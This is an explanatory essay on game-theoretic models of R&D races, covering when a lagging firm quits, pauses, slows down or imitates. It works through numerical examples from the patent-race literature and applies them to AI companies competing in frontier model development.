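# When AI developers drop out of capability races: visible leads, hidden leads and the decision to quit

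## What it means to drop out of a race

In the economics of innovation, a race is a contest in which firms pay to make progress and the first to finish takes all or most of the prize. The usual example is a patent race. If two drug companies pursue the same compound, the one that finishes second gets little for its work. The firm closer to finishing is the leader, the firm behind it is the laggard (many papers write "follower"), and the lead is the difference in their progress. Dropout is a firm's decision to stop paying for progress and give up the prize.

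Economists have modelled such contests since the 1970s, and much of the work is about whether the competitor who is behind keeps going or gives up. AI has made the question current again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose research could end in a disaster for both, and opens with remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic about when each would want to slow down.

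### The parts of a race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), set out most of the parts that later models reuse. Two firms compete for a prize worth V. While a firm does research, it pays a cost c per unit of time and accumulates experience, ω. Experience determines the hazard rate μ(ω), which is the chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that it has not happened yet. Per unit of time, a firm therefore expects to gain μ(ω)V and pays c. The firm that started earlier has more experience and so better odds at every moment, but it can still lose because discovery is partly luck. Either firm may quit at any time, but in this model it cannot come back.

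Two further assumptions make quitting an interesting choice. Research must be worth doing for a firm that is alone in the race, but unprofitable if both firms stay to the end. If both could profit by staying, neither would have a reason to leave, however far behind it was.

The last part is what each firm can observe. In the simplest version, each firm always knows the other's experience, so the lead is visible. A lead is hidden when at least one firm has to infer it.

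### The continue-or-quit rule

A firm stays in a race as long as the expected gain from a little more effort exceeds the cost of that effort. Suppose one more year of work costs 30 and the prize is worth 100. The firm estimates an 80% chance that the research works at all and, if it does, a 50% chance of being first. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, so the firm continues. If the rival pulls ahead and the firm's chance of being first falls to 30%, the expected gain drops to 24 and the firm should quit. Its dropout threshold is a 37.5% chance of being first, where the expected gain equals the cost and the firm is indifferent between continuing and quitting.

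This sum excludes what the firm spent in earlier years. As Reinganum (1982) explains in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, a firm forfeits its research investment to date whether it wins, comes second or fails. Because the money is gone in every case, it has no bearing on whether to stay in the race or drop out. But if past spending brought the firm closer to the discovery, the sum should include that progress, because it raises the chance of winning from here on.

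When a laggard decides whether to quit, the expected gain from continuing also has to include the better position its effort would give it later. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a beginner's chance of success is so low that μ(0)V is less than c, so a firm that looked only at the next instant would never start. It starts because experience accumulates and makes later effort worthwhile. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, separates the two parts of the return in his formula for the best level of effort. Extra effort raises the chance of a discovery right now, and it adds to a stock of knowledge that helps later.

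### Credible threats and reasonable beliefs

A firm's chance of winning depends on what its rival will do, and the rival is making the same calculation. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each firm's plan is the best reply to the other's. The basic version, Nash equilibrium, has an important weakness here because it allows outcomes in which a firm wins by making threats it would never carry out.

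Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates this with a monopolist facing a possible entrant. If the entrant stays out, it earns nothing and the monopolist earns 300. If it enters and the monopolist shares the market, the entrant earns 40, after an entry cost of 10, and the monopolist earns 50. If the monopolist starts a price war instead, the entrant loses 10 and the monopolist earns 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant stays out because the monopolist would fight. But once the entrant is in, the monopolist earns more by sharing, so the threat is empty. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules it out by requiring best replies from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach, so the entrant enters.

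In a race, a laggard's vow to continue no matter what would be an empty threat. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if firms could bind themselves in this way, there would be an equilibrium in which the leader quits and the laggard stays. Subgame perfection rules out that equilibrium, and under their assumptions the result is instead epsilon-preemption, in which an arbitrarily small visible lead makes the rival quit at once.

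Subgame perfection is of little use when firms do not know their positions in the race, because the analyst cannot ask what a firm would do from a position the firm cannot identify. Analysts usually use perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead, in which each firm holds beliefs about what it cannot see, acts as well as it can given those beliefs, and revises them by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, wherever the rule applies.

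Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, changes the entry game to show how this works. The entrant is now weak or strong with equal probability, and the monopolist cannot tell which. A price war earns the monopolist 60 against a weak entrant and 0 against a strong one, while sharing the market still earns 50. At even odds a war earns 30 on average, so the monopolist shares and both types enter. In a second equilibrium, the monopolist believes that any firm that enters has only a 10% chance of being strong. A war would then earn 54 on average, so the monopolist would fight, and both types stay out. Because no firm enters, there is never any evidence for updating this belief by Bayes' rule. Rasmusen calls this equilibrium implausible, but the definition allows it. Models of hidden leads have the same problem, because who quits can depend on how a laggard would interpret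 an event that should never happen in equilibrium.

### Why the first patent races had no laggards

The models that founded this literature cannot produce a laggard that drops out. The three main models come from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1980), and Reinganum's 1982 paper. They differ mostly in how firms pay for research. Loury's firms pay at the outset, Lee and Wilde's pay until a firm makes the discovery, and Reinganum's can vary their effort over time.

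They share an exponential distribution of discovery times, under which the chance of success in the next instant depends only on what the firm is doing now. A firm that has worked for ten years and a firm that began this morning have the same chance today if they spend the same amount today. Economists call this property memorylessness. It is a narrow case of Doraszelski's formula, which gives the hazard rate as λu + γz^ψ, where u is current effort and z is accumulated knowledge. Setting γ to zero gives the memoryless case, in which accumulated knowledge has no effect on the hazard rate.

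Lee and Wilde's expected profit makes the consequence for quitting easy to see. It is

(Vh − x) / (a + h + r) − F,

where h is the firm's own rate of discovery, x its running cost, a the combined rate of its rivals, r the interest rate and F a fixed cost that the firm pays on entry. Once the firm has paid F, only the fraction matters. The rivals' rate a appears in the denominator alone, so it can shrink the value of continuing but can never turn it negative. Take V = 100, h = 0.05 a month, x = 3 and r = 0.01. Against a rival as fast as itself, the firm's place in the race is worth about 18. Against a rival ten times as fast it is worth about 3.6, and that is still better than quitting. A fast rival can keep a firm from entering, if F is more than 3.6, but it cannot drive out a firm that has already paid. In Lee and Wilde's model faster rivals even make the firm spend more.

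In Reinganum's model, each firm's strategy can depend on the date and on how much every firm knows, so a firm could react to a rival's lead. In equilibrium, however, effort depends only on time. Firms do abandon the project, but all at once, at a final date when they conclude that the innovation is infeasible. Reinganum also assumes that firms keep their findings private. This secrecy doesn't disadvantage any firm, because none would have acted on a rival's findings.

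These memoryless models suit questions such as whether more competitors mean more research, but they are unsuited to studying dropout. Fudenberg and colleagues say that a memoryless patent game is not a "race", because no firm can ever pull ahead. A model of quitting must let progress accumulate, either as a stock of experience or as stages that a firm completes one by one.

### Races and wars of attrition

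Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, treats races and wars of attrition as separate games, though they are easy to confuse. In a war of attrition, each side takes losses while it stays and gains if the other leaves first. The standard example has two firms in a market with room for one. Suppose each loses 1 a month while both remain, and a firm left alone collects 3. If the rival leaves in a given month with probability θ, a firm that stays gains 3 with probability θ and loses 1 otherwise. The expected gain equals the expected loss when 3θ = 1 − θ, so in the symmetric equilibrium each firm leaves with probability 1/4 every month, however long both have lasted.

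In a war of attrition, spending builds nothing and only keeps a firm in the contest while it waits for its rival to give up. If neither firm gives up, the contest goes on, whereas a race can end with both firms still in it because one of them finishes. The lead in a race also gives a reason to expect one particular firm to quit, while in a war of attrition between identical firms, only chance or some convention determines which one does.

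A real contest can be both a race and a war of attrition. A laggard may stay in a race partly because it hopes the leader will run out of money. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger from further research is high, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If news of a stop arrives after a short delay, each firm would prefer to stop second, and the race becomes a war of attrition. If the delay is too long, a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time, and in some equilibria neither ever stops.

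### Four kinds of withdrawal in AI

People who talk about an AI company leaving the race may mean any of four things, and the models do not treat them alike.

Permanently ending frontier development, the attempt to build the most capable systems, comes closest to dropout in the models, though the match is imperfect. In the older models, a firm that quits gets nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is irreversible, but the firm keeps earning from the technology it has already built, though less as its rival moves further ahead. This seems closer to the position of an AI company with a product on sale.

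A pause differs from dropping out because the firm means to return. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that firms don't pause, remarking that a firm that stops for a while can only worsen its position. AI executives discuss pausing for a different reason, shared danger, and on the condition that their competitors pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would also pause. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These public statements of preference are weak evidence of what either company would do, and they are no evidence about laggards, since neither man was describing a company that had fallen too far behind.

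A company may also move to a narrower market, for instance by giving up general-purpose models to sell a specialised one. This option raises the value of quitting. In the example above, continuing was worth 40 − 30 = 10. If the same staff could earn 15 in the narrower market, the company should leave the race even though staying would be profitable.

A company may also drop out by building its products on a model that a rival paid to develop. The closest parallel in the theory is Reinganum's imitator, who collects a smaller reward after another firm succeeds. She finds that firms put less effort into research when the reward for imitating is larger. They still make some effort even when the reward for imitating equals the reward for winning, because a firm that waits may find that nobody succeeds. This kind of withdrawal is hard to spot from outside because the company still has customers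 and releases products, and only its research spending has changed.

### Three things a firm may not know

"Hidden information" covers several kinds of ignorance, and each enters the continue-or-quit sum at a different place.

A firm's chance of being first depends partly on its rival's position. The firm in the example continues if its chance is 50% and quits if it is 30%, so it has to guess whether its chance is above or below 37.5%. Fudenberg and colleagues show that even a delay in seeing each other's progress can change what firms do, because a firm that is behind can catch up before the leader responds and so may have reason to stay.

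The prospects of the research affect the chance that the project works for anyone. If the firm has even odds of being first, it should quit once it puts the chance of the project working at all below 60%, even if it is level with its rival. An outsider who sees only the exit could easily think the firm quit because it was behind. A rival could make the same mistake, or could correctly take the exit as bad news about the project.

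The third thing is whether the rival is still running. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a detection lag, a random delay before one firm learns that the other has stopped. The delay can hurt both firms. A firm that stops in the hope that its rival will follow cannot count on the rival knowing it has stopped. And a laggard may quit a race it would have won because its rival had already stopped. The firm that gave up when it had a 30% chance of being first had an expected gain of 24, but that gain would have been 80 if its rival had stopped the month before.

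## Visible leads when progress is certain

The strongest theoretical prediction about dropout, called epsilon-preemption, applies when a firm has none of these doubts about its rival or its research. A firm that is even slightly behind quits at once, and the leader finishes at roughly the pace it would have chosen without a rival. Fudenberg and colleagues reached a version of this result, and Harris and Vickers (1985) independently reached another in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*.

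### A three-step race

Two firms take turns. On its turn, a firm either pays 3 to advance one step or quits for good. Both need three steps, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10.

The race can be solved by backward induction, which means working out what a firm would do in the positions closest to the end, then using those answers to settle the earlier positions. A firm with one step left on its turn pays 3 and collects 10, for a gain of 7. A firm with two steps left quits if its rival has one left, because even if it advanced, the rival would finish on the next turn and the firm would have paid 3 for nothing.

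This result determines what happens when both firms have two steps left. The firm whose turn it is pays 3 to advance, which leaves it one step from the end and its rival two. The rival quits, and the leader pays another 3 to finish, for a net gain of 10 − 6 = 4.

The next case is a firm with three steps left whose rival has two. If the firm advances, both have two steps left, but it is the rival's turn. The rival then advances and the firm quits, having lost 3, so it does better to quit straight away. In this race, then, a firm that is one step behind on its own turn always quits.

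The first firm therefore advances at the start, and the second quits without spending anything. The first takes its other two steps alone, pays 9 in total and nets 1, just as a firm with no rival would. If both firms needed four steps, neither would start, because finishing would cost 12 even without competition.

### Quitting with almost even odds

The laggard in the three-step race has no chance of winning if the leader keeps going, so its exit is easy to understand. But Fudenberg and colleagues show that a laggard may quit even when its chance is nearly as good as the leader's. In their experience model, only the discovery depends on luck. Experience builds up at the same steady rate for both firms, so a firm that starts a month late stays a month behind.

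Suppose each year of experience adds about 3 percentage points to a firm's yearly chance of making the discovery. Research costs each firm 10 a year, the prize is 80, and interest is negligible. A firm working alone needs about seven years on average and can expect a profit of about 9. With two firms, the discovery takes about five years on average. Each firm spends about 50 on average for a roughly even chance at 80, so it can expect to lose about 10. A firm whose rival has a month's head start would win about 49% of the time if both stayed to the end, but in equilibrium it never starts.

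About fourteen months into the race, the leader has enough experience that it would expect to gain from staying even if its rival never left. The rival, with a month less experience, would still expect a loss from staying to the end, so it would quit at that point. A week earlier, the leader would stay because it expects to be alone soon. The rival expects to quit soon, and a week of research at this stage costs more than the small chance of an immediate discovery is worth, so it should quit then instead. The same argument applies to each earlier week, so the rival should quit at the start.

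The size of the prize matters here in a way it doesn't in the three-step race. If the prize were 110 instead of 80, both firms could expect to profit by staying, so neither would quit. In the three-step race, the second firm would quit even if the prize were 100, because it would be paying for steps towards a prize that the leader is certain to reach first.

### The assumptions behind the result

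These results depend on progress being certain and on each firm seeing the other's progress immediately. If a step could fail, a laggard might stay in the race, hoping that the leader would get stuck. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), where progress is random, the follower makes less effort than the leader, and both work harder as the gap closes. If the laggard could take a step before the leader noticed, it might catch up.

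The laggard must also have no way to overtake. This condition still allows the laggard to move faster than the leader for a while, provided the leader can always respond in time to remain the favourite.

Finally, the winner must take all or most of the prize. In the three-step race, the second firm would have to pay 9 to finish, so it would not start for a second prize worth less than 9. If second place paid 9.50, it would finish and make a profit of 0.50. These models therefore don't apply to a company that can make a good profit as the second-best supplier.

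### When the firms differ

In the three-step race, valuing the prize more doesn't help a laggard, because neither firm can move more than one step a turn. In Harris and Vickers's model, each firm chooses how much effort to make each turn, so which one quits depends on how far each has to go, how much it values the prize, how efficiently it turns money into progress, and how heavily it discounts the future.

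Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, simplifies their model enough to solve it by hand. On each turn a firm may stand still, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each firm, say 6.50. A firm that stands still may move again later, but in equilibrium a firm that gives up never does.

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) sets out the full solution, which gives each firm a list of critical distances from the finish. The first is the greatest distance the firm can cover in one turn without spending more than the prize is worth to it, which is two steps in Osborne's race. The second is the greatest distance from which the firm can get within the first distance in one turn and then finish unopposed without a loss. This is four steps, since the firm can take two steps for 4 and then two single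 steps for 2, and the total of 6 is less than 6.50. The later distances are found in the same way.

The table gives the list for Osborne's firm and two weaker ones. The firm that values the prize at 4.50 comes from one of Osborne's exercises.

| Firm | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize worth 6.50, two steps cost 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Prize worth 4.50, two steps cost 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
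| Prize worth 6.50, two steps cost 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A firm wins regardless of who moves first if, in at least one column, it is within its own critical distance and its rival is outside the rival's. If neither firm has such a column, the first to move wins, unless both are so far away that neither starts.

Both firms start four steps from the finish. If they are identical, the first to move spends 4 to take two steps at once, the other gives up, and the leader takes the last two steps one at a time. But a rival that values the prize at only 4.50 gives up even when it moves first, because to secure the lead it would have to open with a double step, bringing its total cost to 6. A rival that values the prize at 6.50 but has to pay 6 for a double step also gives up. In both cases the rival quits because it fears the stronger firm would speed up, and the stronger firm then takes every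 step one at a time.

If the firms are different enough, the one further from the finish can win. In one version of the model, Vickers finds that a straight line separates the positions from which each firm wins. The line tilts in favour of the firm that values the prize more or discounts the future less. He gives the example of an established company with a sales network competing with a newcomer that would have to build one. The patent is worth more to the established company, which may also have more research experience and cheaper finance, so the newcomer might not try.

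The order of moves matters less than the examples suggest. Vickers shows that as turns become very short, the set of starting positions from which the first mover wins shrinks to almost nothing. This holds only if crash spending achieves very little in a very short time. Otherwise, a firm could still buy a decisive lead in one turn.

A firm also needs money to threaten to speed up. If both firms start three steps from the finish in Osborne's race, the first mover wins with three single steps and spends 3. But if the rival answered the first step with one of its own, the leader would have to take two steps at once, raising its total spending to 5. Osborne points out that a firm with a debt limit of 3 can't make this threat, even though it would have spent only 3 without the limit. Its rival would fight and win, so the firm with the debt limit should not start. A laggard may therefore stay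 in a race because it can see that the leader is short of funds.

### Racing only to block a rival

A firm may enter a race only to stop someone else from winning. Vickers and Harris also studied a monopolist that has no use for a patent but would lose its monopoly if a challenger obtained it. The monopolist only has to get close enough to the finish that it could beat the challenger there if the challenger moved.

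This gives the monopolist a large advantage. It only has to weigh its potential loss against the cost of its next move, because both firms stop once its monopoly is safe, whereas an ordinary competitor has to weigh the prize against the cost of all the remaining work. As a result, the challenger may give up even if it is closer to the finish, better at research and keener to win than the monopolist is to stop it. Both firms then abandon the research, and nobody makes the discovery.

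### What the race costs when nobody sees one

In the three-step race, the laggard quits at once, so the winner spends 9, the loser spends nothing, and society avoids paying for the same research twice. But moving first is worth 1, and the example gives one firm this advantage for free. If the firms had to compete for the first move, each would pay up to 1 to get it, and the winner could spend its whole profit before the race began.

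The savings also depend on one firm being ahead. In a second model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm is certain to make the discovery once it has accumulated a fixed number of units of knowledge. In each period, both firms decide at the same time whether to add no units, one or two, and two units cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more units behind quits. A firm one unit behind may try to catch up, because each firm sees the other's latest effort only after a delay. As that delay shrinks to zero, so does the largest gap that a firm will try to close.

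Firms that are level behave very differently. Suppose the prize is 90, and adding one unit of progress in a period costs 8 while adding two costs 20. If both firms have four units to go, both add two units each period until they finish together, and a coin toss decides who gets the prize. Together they spend 80, whereas a single firm would have spent 32. If both have six units to go, each chooses at random between stopping, adding one unit and adding two. One of them eventually becomes a monopolist, but each firm's expected profit at the start is zero, compared with 42 for a firm with no rival.

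A larger prize lengthens the part of the race in which level firms work at full effort, but it doesn't bring back a firm that is two units behind. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the extra competition is wasteful in their model unless the earlier discovery is worth the additional cost. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, cautions that the usual finding of excessive research spending depends critically on the assumption that the winner takes all.

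Competition can raise the winner's spending even when only one firm ever does any research. When two identical firms start four steps from the finish in Osborne's race, the winner spends 6, compared with 4 if it had no rival. The rival never takes a step, but only because the winner hurries at the start to keep it out. After the first turn, the winner behaves as though it were alone. Harris and Vickers find the same in their general model, where competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage of the race, if at all.

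This makes the theory difficult to check against real industries. An outsider who sees one company working at a comfortable pace can't tell whether nobody else was interested or a rival saw the gap and stayed out. The difference would show up only at the beginning, in a hurried start or spending to get a head start, and that period may be long past by the time anyone looks.

A laggard that keeps working is easier to see, and it counts against the prediction. Doraszelski cites the race to sequence the human genome. Celera Genomics, a private company, entered in 1998 as the underdog. The public Human Genome Project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003 and working much faster, but Celera completed a draft first, in 2000. Celera's ability to overtake violates at least one of the assumptions. The race also involved a public project, which had reasons to continue unrelated to winning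 a patent.

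## Visible leads when progress is uncertain

When progress depends partly on luck, a small lead no longer makes the laggard quit at once. The gap at which it quits depends on the size of the prize and on what it can earn or copy during the race.

### A race to two breakthroughs

Suppose two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a prize worth V. Staying in the race costs a firm 1 a year, and its next breakthrough takes a year on average but could come tomorrow or in five years. Each firm sees the other's breakthroughs immediately, and interest is negligible. Time already spent waiting for a breakthrough doesn't shorten the expected wait, so a firm makes progress only by completing one.

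As in the three-step race, we solve this race backward from the end. When both firms need one more breakthrough, each is equally likely to get it first, and the wait averages half a year because both are working. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore V/2 − 1/2, or (V − 1)/2.

Now suppose the leader needs one breakthrough and the laggard needs two. The laggard pays 1 a year for a breakthrough rate of 1 a year. A breakthrough would draw it level with the leader, and that position is worth (V − 1)/2. Staying is worthwhile only if (V − 1)/2 is more than 1, so the prize, V, must exceed 3. The leader may win in the meantime, but the laggard's costs would then stop too, so this doesn't change the threshold.

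Adding up the whole race gives the same answer. The laggard has a one-in-two chance of drawing level before the leader finishes, and then a one-in-two chance of winning, so its overall chance of winning is one in four. On average, it works for nine months, which costs 0.75. A quarter of the prize exceeds that cost only if the prize is above 3.

At a prize of 2.8, the laggard's chance of winning is worth 0.70 but staying in costs 0.75, so it quits as soon as its rival makes the first breakthrough. (If it couldn't see the breakthrough, it would have to guess whether it was behind.) The leader carries on alone and expects a profit of 1.8. Both firms still had a reason to start, because each had an even chance of becoming the leader and an expected profit of 0.4. Both will start for any prize above 2. If the prize is between 2 and 3, the laggard then drops out and the leader continues alone.

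A bigger prize can leave both firms worse off. When the prize rises from 2.8 to 3.2, the laggard stays in the race, so the value of the leader's position falls from 1.8 to 1.65. Each firm's expected profit at the start also falls, from 0.4 to 0.35.

Each additional leader raises the prize a laggard needs to stay in the race. If m leaders need one breakthrough each and the laggard draws level with them, all m + 1 firms have equal chances and each expects (V − 1)/(m + 1). This is more than 1 only if the prize V exceeds m + 2. With a prize of 3.5, a laggard would stay against one leader but quit against two.

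### How large a lead ends the race

In a longer race, the laggard can fall more than one breakthrough behind. The table shows when the laggard stays in the race if the leader needs only one more breakthrough.

| Breakthroughs the laggard needs | Its chance of winning if it stays | It stays if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 15 |

With a prize of 10, the laggard stays when it is one or two breakthroughs behind and quits when it is three behind.

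*Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987) models two firms that spend money on research and gain experience, which raises their chance of discovering an invention. Learning is random, so firms that spend the same amount can end up with different amounts of experience. If the firms are identical, the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader never drops out and the laggard drops out if the leader gains a significant lead. This outcome falls between vigorous competition, where both firms stay throughout, and natural monopoly, where there is only room for one.

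In the two-breakthrough race, a leader identical to the laggard stays because it has more to gain from its next breakthrough. That breakthrough would win it the whole prize, while the laggard pays just as much for one that would only give it an even chance. Whenever the laggard can profit from staying, the leader can profit more. The leader would stay even if the laggard threatened to stay regardless, because it needs only one breakthrough and so gains from staying at any prize above 1.

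But Lippman and McCardle find that the leader may quit if the firms value the invention differently or one is better at research. Suppose the leader needs two breakthroughs and its rival needs three, and the prize is worth 2.1 to the leader and 10 to the rival. Working alone, the leader would spend 2 on average and could expect a small profit. But the rival won't leave, because a firm that values the prize at 10 stays even when it needs three breakthroughs and its opponent needs one, so the leader quits.

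If both firms stay to the end, the leader wins about 69% of the time. That chance is worth 1.44 to the leader, but it expects to spend 1.56. Planning to leave as soon as its rival draws level would only reduce its expected loss to about 0.02, so it quits while it is still ahead. Only the ratio of the prize to the yearly cost matters here, so the result would be the same if both firms valued the prize at 10 and the leader's research cost nearly five times as much as its rival's.

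### Slowing down instead of quitting

In the models discussed so far, a firm could only stay or quit. In most models with random progress, it can also choose how hard to work, and a firm that is behind may slow down long before it quits.

Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the laggard, a pattern economists call increasing dominance because a laggard that works less tends to fall further behind. Their main model has one dimension, like a tug-of-war in which only the gap between the two sides counts. In their second model, which has two dimensions, the leader works harder only under certain conditions.

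*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found a similar pattern in a two-stage race. The leader works harder than the laggard, but if the laggard draws level, both speed up. Each firm pays a fixed cost to stay in the race and can pay more to raise its chance of a breakthrough, though each further increase costs more than the last. The laggard quits if drawing level is worth less to it than the lowest average cost of a breakthrough. In the two-breakthrough race above, that cost was 1.

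A numerical example shows how much spending can vary with position in the race. Suppose a firm pays 1 a year to remain active and another 10q² a year for a rate of q breakthroughs a year, with no discounting. At the cheapest speed, a breakthrough costs about 6.3 on average, and the laggard quits if the prize is below about 21.6. With a prize of 30 the laggard stays, and Grossman and Shapiro's equations give the following spending.

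| Position | Spending per year |
|---|---|
| Neither firm has a breakthrough | 4.5 each |
| One firm has a breakthrough | Leader 5.2, laggard 2.7 |
| Both firms have a breakthrough | 11.7 each |

The laggard cuts its spending by about 40% when it falls behind, then more than quadruples it if it catches up. If the prize were 20 instead, the laggard would quit and the leader would cut its spending from 3.7 a year to 2.

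Grossman and Shapiro also ran simulations over a wide range of prizes and costs. A laggard never spent more after falling behind in these simulations, although they constructed a special case in which it does. Quitting was most likely when the fixed cost was high, the prize was small, extra speed was expensive or firms discounted the future heavily. Without a fixed cost, a laggard would slow down but never quit, because it could always buy a small chance of success for less than that chance was worth.

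### When the laggard works harder

Doraszelski reaches the opposite conclusion about effort. In his model, accumulated knowledge can lead to a discovery even without new work, so a firm that already knows a lot can ease off. He calls this the pure knowledge effect. The leader eases off more than the laggard, so the gap closes.

How often the laggard outspends the leader depends on how knowledge affects a firm's chance of discovery. If the chance rises in proportion to knowledge, the laggard outspends the leader across the hundreds of combinations of costs, prizes and other parameters that Doraszelski tested. But if doubling a firm's knowledge quadruples the part of its chance that comes from knowledge, the laggard always outspends the leader in only 13% of the combinations. In the rest, it may hold back until it has built up enough knowledge.

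The laggard is still less likely to win. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the laggard starts with no knowledge, while the leader has one and a half times the level of knowledge at which both would eventually settle. The laggard spends more than the leader at every moment but wins only 28% of the time. The leader can spend less because it loses little of its advantage by doing so.

Doraszelski's firms pay only for new work, not to remain in the race, so a firm can stop spending and keep whatever chance its knowledge gives it. Laggards therefore have no reason to quit, and these results don't show that they would refuse to if they had one. An organisation that has to pay for staff and equipment to keep its knowledge useful is closer to Grossman and Shapiro's model. Doraszelski suggests that if past knowledge were useless without current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working,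 and the result would shift back towards increasing dominance.

### Overtaking the leader

Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the possibility of leapfrogging, in which a laggard jumps ahead before the leader can respond, keeps firms competing when there is room for only one. At a prize of 2.4, the two-breakthrough race has room for only one firm, since each would lose 0.05 on average if both stayed to the end. Both start anyway, because each may make the first breakthrough and drive the other out.

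The same can happen when one firm has a head start. In their two-stage model, the firm that started earlier is more likely to make a preliminary discovery first, but the firm that started later may get lucky and beat it. The later firm's chance of winning then jumps, and the former leader may quit even though it has worked longer.

The laggard can lose this opportunity over time. After enough work on the first stage, a firm will stay in the race even if its rival makes the preliminary discovery, because it expects to make the same discovery soon. Depending on the costs and the prize, the laggard either never competes, competes until the leader has done this much work, or continues after that. In the last two cases, it leaves earlier if the leader makes the preliminary discovery while the laggard still has too little experience to continue.

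A laggard may also be able to choose how much it relies on luck. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studies firms that can either advance at a steady pace or try a risky approach at the same cost. Only the firm in front can make the discovery. A laggard would never close the gap at the steady pace, so it always takes the risky approach, however poor the average result. It quits when the lead reaches a threshold, k*.

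If the risky approach is as fast on average as the steady one, Liu's equations give this threshold:

k* = σ / √(2(r + λ)) × arccosh[(φ + √(φ² + 8)) / 4]

Here σ measures how unpredictable the risky approach is, r is the interest rate and λ is the rate at which the leader makes the discovery. φ = λV/c is the leader's expected gain per year divided by its cost, and arccosh is a function that starts at zero and grows slowly.

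Suppose the leader makes the discovery at a rate of 1 a year, research costs 1 a year, the prize is 3 and interest is negligible. If the standard deviation of a year's risky progress equals a year of steady progress, the laggard quits when it is about ten months behind. With a prize of 10, it quits at about twenty months. Halving the standard deviation halves both figures. As the standard deviation approaches zero, so does the threshold, which gives epsilon-preemption as the limiting case: the laggard can't catch up by luck, so any lead makes it quit.

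In this model, a faster discovery rate makes the race more profitable, which keeps the laggard in, but it also gives the laggard less time to catch up. As the rate rises from a low level, the threshold first increases and then decreases.

The leader may gamble too, if the risky approach is slightly faster on average than the steady one. It does so when the laggard is close to quitting, hoping to push it out, because the leader is then far enough ahead that a bad result would do little harm. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which models a two-stage race, also finds that the laggard is more likely to choose a riskier path and that the leader invests more. In Liu's model a laggard gambles as soon as it falls behind, however small the gap, so an outsider who sees a company turn to long shots can't conclude that it is about to give up.

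### Copying or buying the leader's work

Imitation can keep a laggard in the race or give it a reason to leave, depending on what the laggard copies and when. Suppose the laggard in the two-breakthrough race can learn from the leader's first breakthrough, so that its own first breakthrough arrives at a rate of 2 a year instead of 1. It then expects two chances to draw level for each unit it spends, so it stays if the prize exceeds 2. At a prize of 2.8, it continues, whereas without imitation it would have quit.

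Copying the finished product has a different effect, which depends on whether the loser must stay in the race to do it. Suppose the loser can earn 0.1 by copying, but only if it still has a research team at work when the winner finishes. At a prize of 2.8, this is enough to keep the laggard in. If a firm can copy just as well after quitting, it earns the 0.1 either way. Winning then adds only 2.7 to what it would get anyway, so it has slightly more reason to quit.

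Which of these cases applies depends partly on whether a firm needs to do its own research to use what others discover, an idea economists call absorptive capacity. Doraszelski notes the evidence for it but leaves it out of his model, where the loser receives its reward however little it spends. In his model, as in Reinganum's, larger rewards for imitation reduce effort, and the race becomes a waiting game if imitating pays as much as winning.

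The leader may also license its breakthrough. At a prize of 3.2, the two firms' positions are worth 1.70 in total if the laggard has to do the research itself. If the leader licenses its first breakthrough immediately, they are worth 2.20, because the laggard doesn't have to pay to repeat the work. The firms therefore have an extra 0.50 to share, as long as the licence fee makes up for the leader's lost advantage.

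If the laggard would otherwise quit, a licence brings it back into the race. In the two-breakthrough example, this gains the firms nothing. Grossman and Shapiro find that licensing can still be profitable when firms discount the future heavily, because two laboratories finish sooner than one, particularly if speeding up a single laboratory is expensive. They also consider a patent on the first breakthrough, which legally forces the laggard out.

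### Income earned on the way

A laggard may stay because the work brings in income that covers part of its cost. If a firm earns 0.1 a year from being in the two-breakthrough race, its net cost is 0.9 and the threshold falls from 3 to 2.7. Only income the firm would lose by quitting lowers the threshold. Profits from an unrelated business may help it afford the race, but they don't make the race a better investment.

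Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *Multi-battle contests*, find that even a large lead doesn't fully discourage the laggard in a race where two firms can earn a reward for each stage as well as the final prize. In each stage, both firms choose how much to spend, the bigger spender wins, and neither gets its money back. The first to win a required number of stages takes the final prize.

The firm that spends more always wins the battle here, so the only uncertainty is how much each firm will spend. Firms have to vary their spending unpredictably because a rival could beat any predictable amount by spending slightly more. If two firms value the final prize equally and winning a single battle earns nothing, a firm that falls one battle behind gives up. Catching up would only bring it level with its rival, and the two would then compete so hard that neither could expect a profit.

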